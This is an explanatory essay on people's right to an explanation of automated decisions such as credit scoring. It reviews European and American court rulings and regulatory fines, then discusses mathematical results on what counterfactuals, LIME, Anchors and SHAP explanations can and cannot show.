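American rules, by contrast, permit the letter with three reason codes. The points table is itself an algorithm, but Ruth could easily read it. The court objected to explanations that are not concise and intelligible, and that objection hardly applies to a table with four rows.

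A statement about card use without the 60% figure is harder to judge. It would follow the court's suggestion about different data, but Ruth would still have to guess what the bank had on file. The requirement that she understand "which" data the bank used arguably entitles her to the figure, and she can ask for a copy of her data in any case.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet did not want to reveal how its scoring worked. The CJEU set out a procedure for such cases, which also covers explanations that would expose other people's data:

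1. The organisation identifies the information that it considers protected.
2. It gives that information to the data protection authority or the court, not to the person who asked.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's rights against the organisation's interests.
4. The person receives as much as the authority or court decides she should have.

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, so someone must examine the information and weigh the interests in each case.

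Commentators disagree about how much CK won. Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions. It requires explanations they can understand but excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure, which makes it harder for them to assess a system independently. Others are much more positive. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the judgment as requiring "detailed information on the data and formulas", and the blog datenschutz notizen describes a comprehensive right to information.

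Taylor Wessing's summary seems to overstate the role of formulas, given that the court held that an algorithm alone would not be enough. But Metikoš may go slightly too far in the other direction. Even if a formula is not a sufficient explanation, people might still be able to obtain one in addition to an explanation. A claimant could argue that she needs the formula to check what the organisation told her. The organisation would presumably reply that the test is whether she herself understands the explanation, and that the formula would not help her do so.

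The reply overlooks that CK might need to hire an expert. If her score was good and the operator still refused her for poor credit, then the score, the pass mark or somebody's account of them was wrong. A readable summary from Dun & Bradstreet could not settle which, since the summary might contain the mistake. Someone would have to rerun the calculation. The court's procedure would let the data protection authority or the judge do this with the withheld material, but that procedure is designed for deciding what to disclose, and an authority with thousands of complaints may not have time to audit a score as well. Metikoš's criticism looks right on this point. The ruling helps someone like Ruth a lot, because she can recognise a wrong card balance, but it is much less useful to someone who has correct data and suspects the arithmetic.

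Critics also object to the expense of pursuing a case. Few people would take a dispute over a €10 phone contract through an authority and several courts, and a company can add another stage by invoking trade secrecy.

### Four claimants against SCHUFA

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the CK test on 21 October 2026, in four nearly identical judgments (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). The claimants already knew far more about their scores than Ruth knows about hers. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 with their stored data and a table of the scores it had sent to companies over the previous year. For each score, the table gave the date, the rating level, the estimated probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. These types included past defaults,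 recent credit activity, use of credit, length of credit history, and general data such as date of birth and gender.

A claimant could see, for example, that SCHUFA regarded her use of credit as a risk, but not how it had reached that rating or how much the rating counted compared with other ratings. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the claimants wanted to know about this procedure and wanted SCHUFA to pay their pre-trial legal costs.

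The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had largely agreed with the claimants in 2025. SCHUFA appealed in all four cases, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the rulings that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. It also found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague, which they will have to rewrite.

But the court's reasons are much better for consumers than the result. Rijo reports that where a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighted those ratings. It cannot refuse with a general claim that this would reveal a protected algorithm. This is a clear change from 2014, when another panel of the same court let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) describes an earlier legal position that protected both the weights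 and the groups with which SCHUFA compared people. SCHUFA can still claim secrecy for particular details, but it will have to say which ones and let a court weigh the claim.

The judges also made it easier for a refused customer to prove that a score mattered, since the customer cannot see how the company made its decision. The court named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company turns the customer down shortly afterwards, judges will now presume that the score was the cause. SCHUFA then has to give them a reason to think otherwise. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule.

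Hubrig objects to the other half of the ruling, which gives people a right to the weights only after they have been refused a loan, a flat or a phone contract. Hubrig argues that this turns a right meant to give citizens control over their data into a tool for limiting damage after the event.

How serious this is depends on what the person wants to do. Anyone can ask for a copy of their data at any time, so an applicant could find an out-of-date balance before a bank sees it. But to plan, Vaassen's student needed to know before applying how the system weighed things, and under the German ruling she would learn this about a credit score only after a refusal. A journalist or campaigner who wants to know whether the weights are fair would have to find someone who had already been turned down.

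The court also questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. If companies don't receive this score, they can't have relied on it to refuse anyone. That reasoning is logical, but it may leave people with the weakest right to an explanation of the score they are most likely to have seen.

None of the four claimants has yet received the explanation they asked for, and the letters in dispute are now three years old. Since the spring, SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November. The rulings interpret the GDPR rather than SCHUFA's old formula, so they will still matter to other companies that score people.

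### An Austrian request that took five years

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) dealt with a similar question on 11 June 2026, and its full judgment shows how a request can fail. In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit rating in a credit agency's database. Two years later, he asked the agency what data it held on him. When he got no adequate answer, he complained to the data protection authority, which in January 2022 ordered the agency to give him the information about automated decisions that the GDPR requires. The agency appealed and lost in November 2025.

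The lower court had found that the mail-order company might check a customer's credit before allowing payment by instalments or on invoice, and that a bad rating could lead to an automatic refusal. It thought this was enough. The agency's lawyers questioned whether the agency could owe an explanation because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about the man asking for it.

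The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sided with the agency. It held that the right to information about the logic applies only if a concrete automated decision had legal effects on the person or affected him in a similarly serious way. The mere possibility of such a decision is not enough, as the court had already held in December 2025. It set aside the lower court's ruling because the lower court had not determined whether the retailer had refused this man anything.

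The German presumption might not have helped him. It makes it easier to prove that a score caused a refusal, but people still have to show that they were refused. Ruth can easily do that with her letter, but it is much harder for an online shopper, because a shop can leave "pay by invoice" off the list of options. The shopper may never learn that a computer made a decision about him, so he cannot point to the decision that would entitle him to an explanation.

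### Uber's automatic deactivations

Regulators can act without waiting for each person to prove a case. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. CNIL, the French authority, worked with the Dutch one on the case and gives the background in *Automated decisions* (2026). A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam.

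The fine covers two kinds of deactivation. Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts temporarily when it detected possible fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers' ratings were too low. The regulators found that no human intervened in these decisions, which cut off drivers' income from the platform.

The trade publication PPC Land reports that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped. It also reports that Uber committed a second breach by not adequately informing drivers that it was making automated decisions about them. The authority did not divide the fine between the two breaches, so the amount attributable to poor transparency is unknown. In 2023, the authority had fined Uber €10 million for failures that concerned only information, including being unclear about how long it kept drivers' data and making it hard for them to request a copy.

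The fine is not final because Uber has appealed. The company is also still contesting the 2023 fine and another of €290 million from 2024. A spokesperson told Reuters (*Netherlands*, 2026) that Uber's policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute decisions. This does not necessarily contradict the regulators, because the statement describes Uber's current policies and the finding concerns a period that ended in 2022. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced.

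An earlier Dutch case was mainly about whether a human review was real. Several drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber said that its staff had looked at each case. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no sign that this review was much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions well enough for the drivers to check whether they were correct and lawful. That order was more directly useful to drivers than the fine, which punishes the company but gives drivers no explanation of why the software flagged them.

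### Teachers' scores in Houston

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its constitution requires public bodies to follow fair procedures, known as due process, before taking away someone's liberty or property. The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved, using a model from the software company SAS, and relied on the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. Vredenburgh describes the same kind of model being used in Washington.

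Teachers received their scores and general information about the method. SAS kept the equations and source code secret, and the district did not check the scores. During the teachers' union's lawsuit, an expert for the teachers got limited access to the software but could not reproduce the scores.

In May 2017, a federal court rejected several of the teachers' claims but allowed the one about fair procedure to go to trial. The judge reasoned that anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district had also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score. The model compared teachers with each other, so correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which was expensive and could change everybody else's results. That reason does not apply to Ruth's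 bank, which can change her card balance without affecting any other applicant.

The judge treated trade secrets differently than the CJEU did, holding that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to SAS's code. If the secrecy made fair procedure impossible, the proper remedy was for the district to stop using secret scores for such decisions, while SAS could keep its code secret. The two sides settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores that the teachers could not verify.

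This remedy is attractive because it makes the organisation that chose a secret system bear the consequences of the secrecy. But it binds only public bodies, and American courts have not applied it consistently. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, although the judge had seen a risk score from a program whose maker would not reveal how it worked. The court noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to carry written warnings about such scores. A clerk can check that a report contains the warnings, but a defendant could not learn from them why his score was high.

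### Which disputes reach a court

Judgments are good evidence of what the law demands and, because both sides could challenge the facts, of what happened in each case, but they don't show what usually happens. CK, the SCHUFA claimants and the Uber drivers all knew or suspected that a computer had judged them, and they persisted for years. The drivers had support from a human rights organisation, and the Houston teachers had a union. Many people don't get as far as asking about a decision. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in after a computer had made a decision about them.

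Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people, and 300 of their files contain a wrong figure like Ruth's. Thirty of those 300 people suspect an error, and ten complain. The bank corrects nine of the files within a week and fights the tenth case to judgment. Someone who studied only court records would find one complaint and one bank that refused to explain itself, and might conclude that banks always resist. They could not learn that the bank corrected nine of the ten errors people complained about or, far more importantly, that 290 people with wrong files never complained.

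Success rates in court are misleading for a related reason, which the American legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out in 1984. When both sides can predict who would win, they tend to settle to avoid the expense of a trial, so the disputes that reach judgment are disproportionately the uncertain ones. If claimants won half of all explanation cases, it would not follow that half of all explanations were inadequate. A company that knows its explanation letters would fail in court may give a persistent customer what she wants, and then no court rules on the letters.

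Enforcement figures have similar limits. PPC Land cites European statistics showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases from 2018 to 2023. This could mean that serious breaches are rare, that the authority prefers warnings, or that it lacks the staff to investigate. The Uber fine doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a regulator with few investigators has good reason to assign them to a very large company.

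Courts also rule on whether an explanation *should* enable someone to understand and challenge a decision, without testing whether it does. A judge who approves a letter has read it with lawyers there to argue over its wording, while Ruth would read hers alone. The judge's approval would be weak evidence that she, or most people like her, would spot the wrong balance.

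## Mathematical results on what explanations can show

A court can order a bank to send Ruth an explanation that lets her challenge its decision. But some kinds of explanation may not contain enough information for that, however clearly the bank writes them. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) define what makes a refusal wrong, then use mathematics to work out which kinds of evidence could show that it was.

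### When a refusal is wrong

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let $y$ be 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about the same person:

| Decision | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | $d^*=y$ | Approve the people who would in fact repay |
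| Epistemically correct | $d(x)=1$ if $p(x)>\tau$, otherwise 0 | Approve people whose true features $x$ give them a high enough chance of repaying |
| Actual | $\hat d(\tilde x)=1$ if $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$, otherwise 0 | Approve people whose features on file, $\tilde x$, lead the model to estimate a high enough chance |

Here $p(x)$ is the true chance that someone with features $x$ repays, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate of that chance, and $\tau$ is the threshold the bank has chosen.

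Suppose Ruth's bank lends to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, 91% of people with her true figures repay, and she would repay too. Approval is then the correct decision in both senses. The bank refuses her because its file wrongly shows card use of 60%, and only 84% of people with those figures repay.

A decision can be correct in one sense and incorrect in the other. If Ruth got the loan, lost her job and defaulted, the approval would turn out to be normatively incorrect. It would still be epistemically correct, because the bank accepted some risk of default when it set the threshold.

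"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own standards. Someone who thinks that 90% is too strict, or that banks shouldn't count length of credit history, has an ethical complaint that these definitions don't cover. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this limit because most disputes end in negotiation, and an organisation should find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. This strategy makes sense if the bank cares about judging each applicant correctly. But a bank that loses little by turning away a good customer may care only about its overall default rate, and then the argument has much less force.

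### Four levels of contestability

The definitions lead to four levels of contestability, which differ in what the decision subject has managed to show:

| Level | What she has shown | Is this refusal wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Yes, by the bank's basic aim |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justified approval | Yes, by the bank's standard for taking risks |
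| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some set of features close to hers | Not necessarily |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some set of features close to hers, even if the decision there is right | Not necessarily |

If her file is accurate, an epistemically incorrect decision about her is also an error "somewhere", since her own features count as close to themselves. Wherever a decision is wrong, the model's estimate is also wrong. The reverse doesn't hold, and most models make some errors near almost everyone.

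The condition about the file matters for Ruth because her bank's scorecard might be perfectly accurate for everyone whose card use is about 60%. A search for model errors around her recorded figures would then find nothing, even though the decision to refuse her is wrong.

### Why a surprising explanation proves little

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea in the best case, where the intuition is correct. They pair each of three common intuitions with a well-known explanation method.

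The continuity rule is that very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual can reveal a conflict with this rule. For example, a model might have one feature, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true chance of repaying. The threshold is 0.5, and "close" means less than 0.1 away. The model's estimate is twice the feature until the feature reaches 0.5, then falls towards zero.

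| Feature, and true chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

An applicant at 0.20 learns that the bank would have approved someone at 0.26. She objects that the two cases are almost identical and deserve the same decision. She is right, but the decision they both deserve is refusal. The model's mistake is about her neighbour. (Freiesleben and colleagues put the neighbour at 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5 and so just misses the threshold; 0.26 avoids the tie.)

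An applicant refused at 0.80 can make the same complaint, since the bank would have approved someone at 0.74, but this time the refusal is wrong. Each applicant has a counterfactual 0.06 away and correctly believes that it deserves the same treatment as their own case. Neither can tell from this whether the refusal or the approval is the mistake.

Such conflicts also occur with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. The tree rejected an applicant for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If larger loans are riskier, at least one of those decisions is wrong, but the bank could remove the conflict by refusing both. The tree was less accurate on test cases than approving everyone would have been (68% against about 70%), so the example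 doesn't show how often a competent lender's model would behave like this.

LIME can reveal a conflict with the monotonicity rule, which holds that more of a good thing should never lower someone's chances. In the one-feature model, an applicant at 0.6 has an estimated chance of 0.8, and the estimate falls as the feature rises. LIME therefore gives the feature a negative weight, although the true chance rises with it. The applicant has found a real fault, but it affects only the estimates, because the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. In a mirror image of the example, the model correctly refuses an applicant at 0.4 despite the same fault. Concluding that the estimates are faulty also requires LIME's straight line to fit the model closely and LIME to vary each feature independently of the others.

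The if-then rules that Anchors produces can conflict with a belief that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Suppose one rule is that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, but we know that everyone below 0.5 should be refused. The model must be wrong about people between 0.25 and 0.5, though it is right about an applicant at 0.55.

The argument is weaker for Anchors than for the other two methods, because the belief doesn't cover the applicant at 0.55. If a correct belief did cover the person the bank refused, it would prove the refusal wrong without any explanation of the model. In practice, however, few such beliefs hold without exception. For example, a very high salary isn't reason enough to lend to someone with very large debts.

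### Wrong figures and missing facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision: wrong feature values, overruling evidence and predictive multiplicity. Ruth has the first kind. If she can prove that her true features are $x$ and not $\tilde x$, and the bank's model gives a different decision for $x$, the decision is epistemically contestable.

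The proof assumes that the model is correct, and the bank can hardly object to that because it relied on the model to refuse her. Ruth must still prove her card balance, and the bank must rerun the score with everything on her file correct. If the file also overstated her income, she might still be refused after both figures are fixed. The result shows only that her true figures meet the bank's standard, not that she would repay.

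The results about intuition don't cover one way a counterfactual can help here. Ruth knows what she owes, so she can use the counterfactual about card use without any belief about how lending should work. On her scorecard, that counterfactual and a card statement are enough to prove that the refusal was wrong. The claim that explanations can show only errors "somewhere" therefore applies to people who suspect a faulty model, but not to someone who can recognise a false fact about herself.

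Overruling evidence is information that the model never used and that would change the decision. If software accuses a student of cheating, for example, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. These could make the accusation unreasonable, even if it was reasonable given the exam answers alone. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, such evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision was normatively incorrect, since nobody can observe in advance whether, for instance, a loan will be repaid. Some mistakes leave no evidence at the time of the decision. Every available fact might suggest that an applicant will default, but she then wins the lottery and repays.

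A theorem supports the case for extra evidence. If the probabilities are exactly right both with and without the extra facts, using those facts never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, this holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and 200 applicants each look 85% likely to repay. It approves them all, and 30 default. If further evidence shows that half of them have a 95% chance and half a 75% chance, the bank approves only the first 100, of whom 5 default, and rejects the other 100, of whom 75 would have repaid. The number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 80.

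The bank's threshold of 80% makes sense if a default is four times as bad for it as losing a good customer, and on that scale its losses fall from 120 to 95. The theorem therefore holds if mistakes are weighted by how bad they are for the bank, which is less reassuring for applicants. The proof also assumes that the bank sees the extra facts about everybody, but in practice people send in only the evidence that helps them.

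The model can't use a fact that isn't one of its inputs, so the applicant has to persuade a person to consider it. Freiesleben and colleagues think organisations should be most willing to listen when their model predicts poorly or its prediction for the case is very uncertain.

### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are equally accurate overall disagree about the same person. It arises because building a model involves choices that the data don't settle. Some are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random choices during training. With a different seed, a bank might have built an equally accurate model that approved different people.

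Freiesleben and colleagues show that this disagreement sets a minimum on the chance of error. For a person whose file is accurate,

$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\geq\;\min\{P(\hat d=1),\;P(\hat d=0)\}$$

where the probabilities are taken over all the models that the bank's process could have produced.

Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 approve an applicant while 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. Either way, the estimated chance that a randomly drawn model gets this applicant wrong is at least 0.30.

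The 0.30 describes how unreliable the process was for this applicant before the bank picked a model, not the chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, all 70 models that refuse are right, including the bank's. Estimating the chance that this refusal is wrong would require further evidence about which side tends to be right when models disagree.

The bound also depends on several assumptions:

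- The models come from the same process, trained on the same data and held to the same standard of performance.
- The bank's model is effectively a random pick, and the bank has no good reason to think it better than the others.
- The bank chooses the other models without looking at the applicant's features, so it can't select ones that agree with it.
- The information on file is correct.

If the last assumption fails, the models can all agree and still be wrong. All 100 would use the same figure of 60% for Ruth's card use, and all 100 might refuse her, so the bound would be zero even though the refusal was wrong. Small samples also tend to understate disagreement. If half of all possible models would approve someone, the true bound is 0.5, but a bank that trains only two will report zero half the time, because the two models agree, and its estimates will average 0.25.

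Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell people how much equally good models disagree about their cases. If 70% of the models support a bank's refusal and 30% don't, that seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically. The policy would also be expensive, because the bank would have to train many models and make sure that each met its fairness standards. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that if an organisation can't provide it, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

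### Which mistakes counterfactuals catch

Requesting a review of a decision takes less evidence than reversing it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a "triggering standard", the evidence needed to start a review, from an "overturn standard", the evidence needed to change the result. They ask only whether counterfactuals can meet the triggering standard. The German loan applicant has a decent case under that standard, because a bank ought to look into why asking for slightly more money would have helped.

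Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is strong evidence by itself. But an applicant is unlikely to receive that sentence, because software that looks for the smallest change, or for useful advice, tends to produce a different counterfactual, such as "If you had one more year of experience, you would have been offered an interview." Both could be true, but advice about recourse leaves out race because people can't change it. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on any true counterfactual about a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change would also have worked.

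Checking a decision for discrimination can take many counterfactuals, because changing one feature at a time can miss it. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of two yes-or-no features takes three counterfactuals, and ten features take 1,023. Even if none of them changes the decision, the model may still discriminate, because it can use a postcode as a stand-in for race, and a counterfactual that changes only race leaves the postcode as it was.

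A second kind of failure occurs when a generally accurate model relies on a pattern that doesn't fit one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that his diet made the difference. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a shortage of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to identify which pattern to question, and his diagnosis is strong enough evidence to override that pattern in his case.

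He needs considerable medical knowledge to make that argument, and it may not get him the result he wants, because showing that a model's reason doesn't apply to someone doesn't prove its conclusion false. Thalassaemia itself often causes fatigue, so the prediction could be right for a different reason.

Counterfactuals handle data errors like Ruth's less efficiently than any other failure. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but one about a larger deposit would not. The bank doesn't know which figure is wrong, so it can't choose the counterfactual that would expose the error. Huang and Grote recommend instead showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

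### Letting people question the model

For the other failures, Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects ask the model their own questions several times. A job applicant could test whether his age or his personality score made the difference, and the company could no longer pick the one counterfactual that suited it. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar, which they call "what-if" access.

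The number of questions would have to be limited to protect the model and other people's private information, so applicants would need to choose their questions carefully. They could start with the explanation they find most likely, or ask one question each about money, work history and personal characteristics. Huang and Grote compare the difficulty to seeing a doctor about a headache, when you know more about your own life than anyone but don't know which parts of it are relevant.

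Huang and Grote suggest that model cards could list the features that matter most on average, and that case workers who know the law and have seen similar disputes could help people decide what to ask. But case workers cost money, and people who are already well off may be quicker to use what they learn to get better results. Huang and Grote don't claim to have found the best system, but they conclude more firmly that nobody should treat counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works by itself.

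### Why SHAP can fit opposite models

Questions put directly to a model also avoid a problem with feature attribution. Suppose a score depends only on income, and applicants fall into three equally large groups. Two possible models are:

| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 40 | 90 |
| £24,000 | 50 | 50 |
| £28,000 | 90 | 40 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

For someone earning £24,000, SHAP attributes −10 points to income under both models, because her score is ten points below average. Earning £4,000 more would raise her score by 40 points under model A but lower it by 10 under model B. The attribution is faithful to both models, but she can't use it to work out whether earning more would raise or lower her score.

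Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. A complete method gives the features shares that add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output. If a model adds up a separate score for each feature, a linear method bases each feature's share on that feature's score alone.

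Now imagine any rule for reading these shares, used to tell models in which more income helps from models in which it hurts. Its sensitivity is the chance of recognising one kind that it can guarantee for every such model, and its specificity is the same guarantee for the other kind. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule that guarantees an 80% chance of recognising models where income hurts can therefore guarantee at most a 20% chance of recognising models where it helps. Someone who ignored the explanation and answered "hurts" 80% of the time would do equally well.

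The proof assumes that the comparison group includes people outside the range the question is about, and that the possible models include fairly flexible ones, such as neural networks. Someone can then change how the model behaves far from the person until the average reaches the required value, without changing how it behaves close to her. The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, which SHAP describes correctly.

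Because a guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In one family of simple curves, the sign of the share was wrong more than a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP performed close to random guessing on almost every task, while LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. These results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also affects models people would build in practice.

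Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with altered inputs, with the number of runs depending on the question. Their formula gives five runs a better than 90% chance of detecting whether small changes in one feature affect the output, if the output can't change too abruptly. With ten features that may vary together, the number rises to about 20,000. A bank or regulator could do that many runs, but an applicant limited to a handful of queries could not.

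### Explanations that depend on a simple model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later explained when the problem goes away, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions about other cases that the original prediction left open. They find that whether an explanation is informative depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

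If she knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown size, SHAP explanations are uninformative in this sense, as are ordinary counterfactuals and Anchors rules that have exceptions. All of them become informative if she knows that the tree applies at most, say, five tests in a row. Collecting more explanations doesn't remove the need for this knowledge, because even with a thousand of them, a sufficiently complicated tree could do anything for inputs they don't cover.

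Two kinds of explanation, however, are informative about any decision tree. One is a rule with no exceptions, because it fixes the decision for everyone it covers. The other is a counterfactual that is certain to be the closest, because every smaller change must then lead to the same refusal. Most software only searches for a close counterfactual and doesn't guarantee that it has found the closest.

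A SHAP share of −5 for card use shows that Ruth got five points fewer than average for it, but not how many she would get if her card use were 20%. She could begin to work that out if she knew that the scorecard has only a few bands for card use. Günther and colleagues recommend sending this sort of information with the explanation, though the recipient would have to trust it or have somebody check it.

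Their definition also requires certainty. People usually reason about what is likely, and few lenders would use a model that approves applicants at 29% card use, refuses them at 28% and approves them again at 27%. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning with probabilities to future research and accept that explanations can be useful hints when the stakes are low.

None of this prevents Ruth from contesting her refusal. The theorems concern inferences about unseen cases, and Ruth needs the model's output for only one case, her own file with the correct balance. If the bank used a complicated model, a promise of approval at 29% wouldn't strictly prove that the model would approve her at 20%, but running it once at 20% would settle the question.

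### Rankings that change with the random seed

American lenders have to name the principal reasons for refusing credit, which usually means ranking features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable when the lender retrains it, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that never changes must be unfaithful to one of the models. They checked the proof by computer.

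In their example, a lender uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which tend to move together. If the lender retrains its model 20 times, SHAP may rank income first in about half the models and the debt ratio first in the other half. The theorem concerns a feature's importance across the whole model, so it doesn't directly prove that one applicant's letter would change, but it gives the lender good reason to check. The proposed remedy is to average over many models and report a tie where the order isn't stable. The lender could then honestly tell an applicant that the two factors counted about equally.

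Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude more broadly from results like these that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to use in reporting those assumptions, including the comparison case. This would help an expert interpret a SHAP chart, but few borrowers would know how to use the list.

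### Checking explanations from outside

The results so far assume that the organisation computes its explanations honestly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect an organisation that made its explanations up. Their auditor collects the data, decisions and explanations of randomly chosen people and looks for contradictions. If the bank tells an applicant by letter that it refuses everyone who resembles them in certain ways, an approval for such a person contradicts that explanation.

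Such people are hard to find. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, an auditor with 10,000 letters will probably find nobody else it applies to. Explanations of models with many features often cover far smaller groups. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that campaigners can't audit explanations by pooling their letters, and that an auditor needs fuller access to the model. Their analysis covers LIME and Anchors but not SHAP.

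In its experiments, *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations known to be honest considerably reduced the average number of questions needed to audit a model, although the worst cases still required many. A regulator should therefore get enough access to verify the explanations before relying on them to examine the model.

### What the proofs leave to be measured

Models A and B provably have the same SHAP share, so a customer cannot use it to tell them apart, however well the explanation is worded or designed. A study might find that people feel better informed after reading such charts, but they could not have learned from the charts which way to change their inputs.

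Whether this matters depends on how complicated the particular lender's model is. A lender can build a model in which a higher income never lowers the score, and an auditor with the code can confirm that. Model B would then be impossible, and a customer who knew about the constraint could safely infer that earning more wouldn't hurt her. The bound on multiplicity also doesn't establish how often real lending models split 70–30 over an applicant or how often they all agree, so someone has to train the models and count.

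Other premises concern people. The proof about wrong feature values assumes that Ruth can already prove her true balance, and what-if access helps her only if she thinks of trying 20%. If she has three questions and uses them all on income, she will learn how a better-paid job would affect her result but won't discover the mistake. Even if she finds it, the argument from the bank's own principles works only if an employee reads her letter, accepts the card statement and has the authority to run the score again.

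## Computer tests of explanation methods

Researchers can test an explanation without asking anyone to read it. They alter the model or its inputs, run the model again, and compare the results with what the explanation implies. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally grounded evaluation. Most of these tests measure faithfulness, and a bank could run some of them on every refusal letter it sends. But researchers have defined faithfulness in several ways, and the same letters can rank in opposite orders under two reasonable definitions.

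### Removing the features called important

If a letter names the features that mattered, then replacing them with neutral values should change the output a lot. Jay DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two scores in 2020. The tester takes the named features $R$, replaces them, and records how far the model's score $s$ for the decision falls. Then the tester does the reverse, keeping the named features and replacing all the others:

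$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's file, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the file with the named features replaced, and $x^{R}$ is the file with only those features kept. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the decision depended on the named features. A low sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means those features almost account for the decision by themselves.

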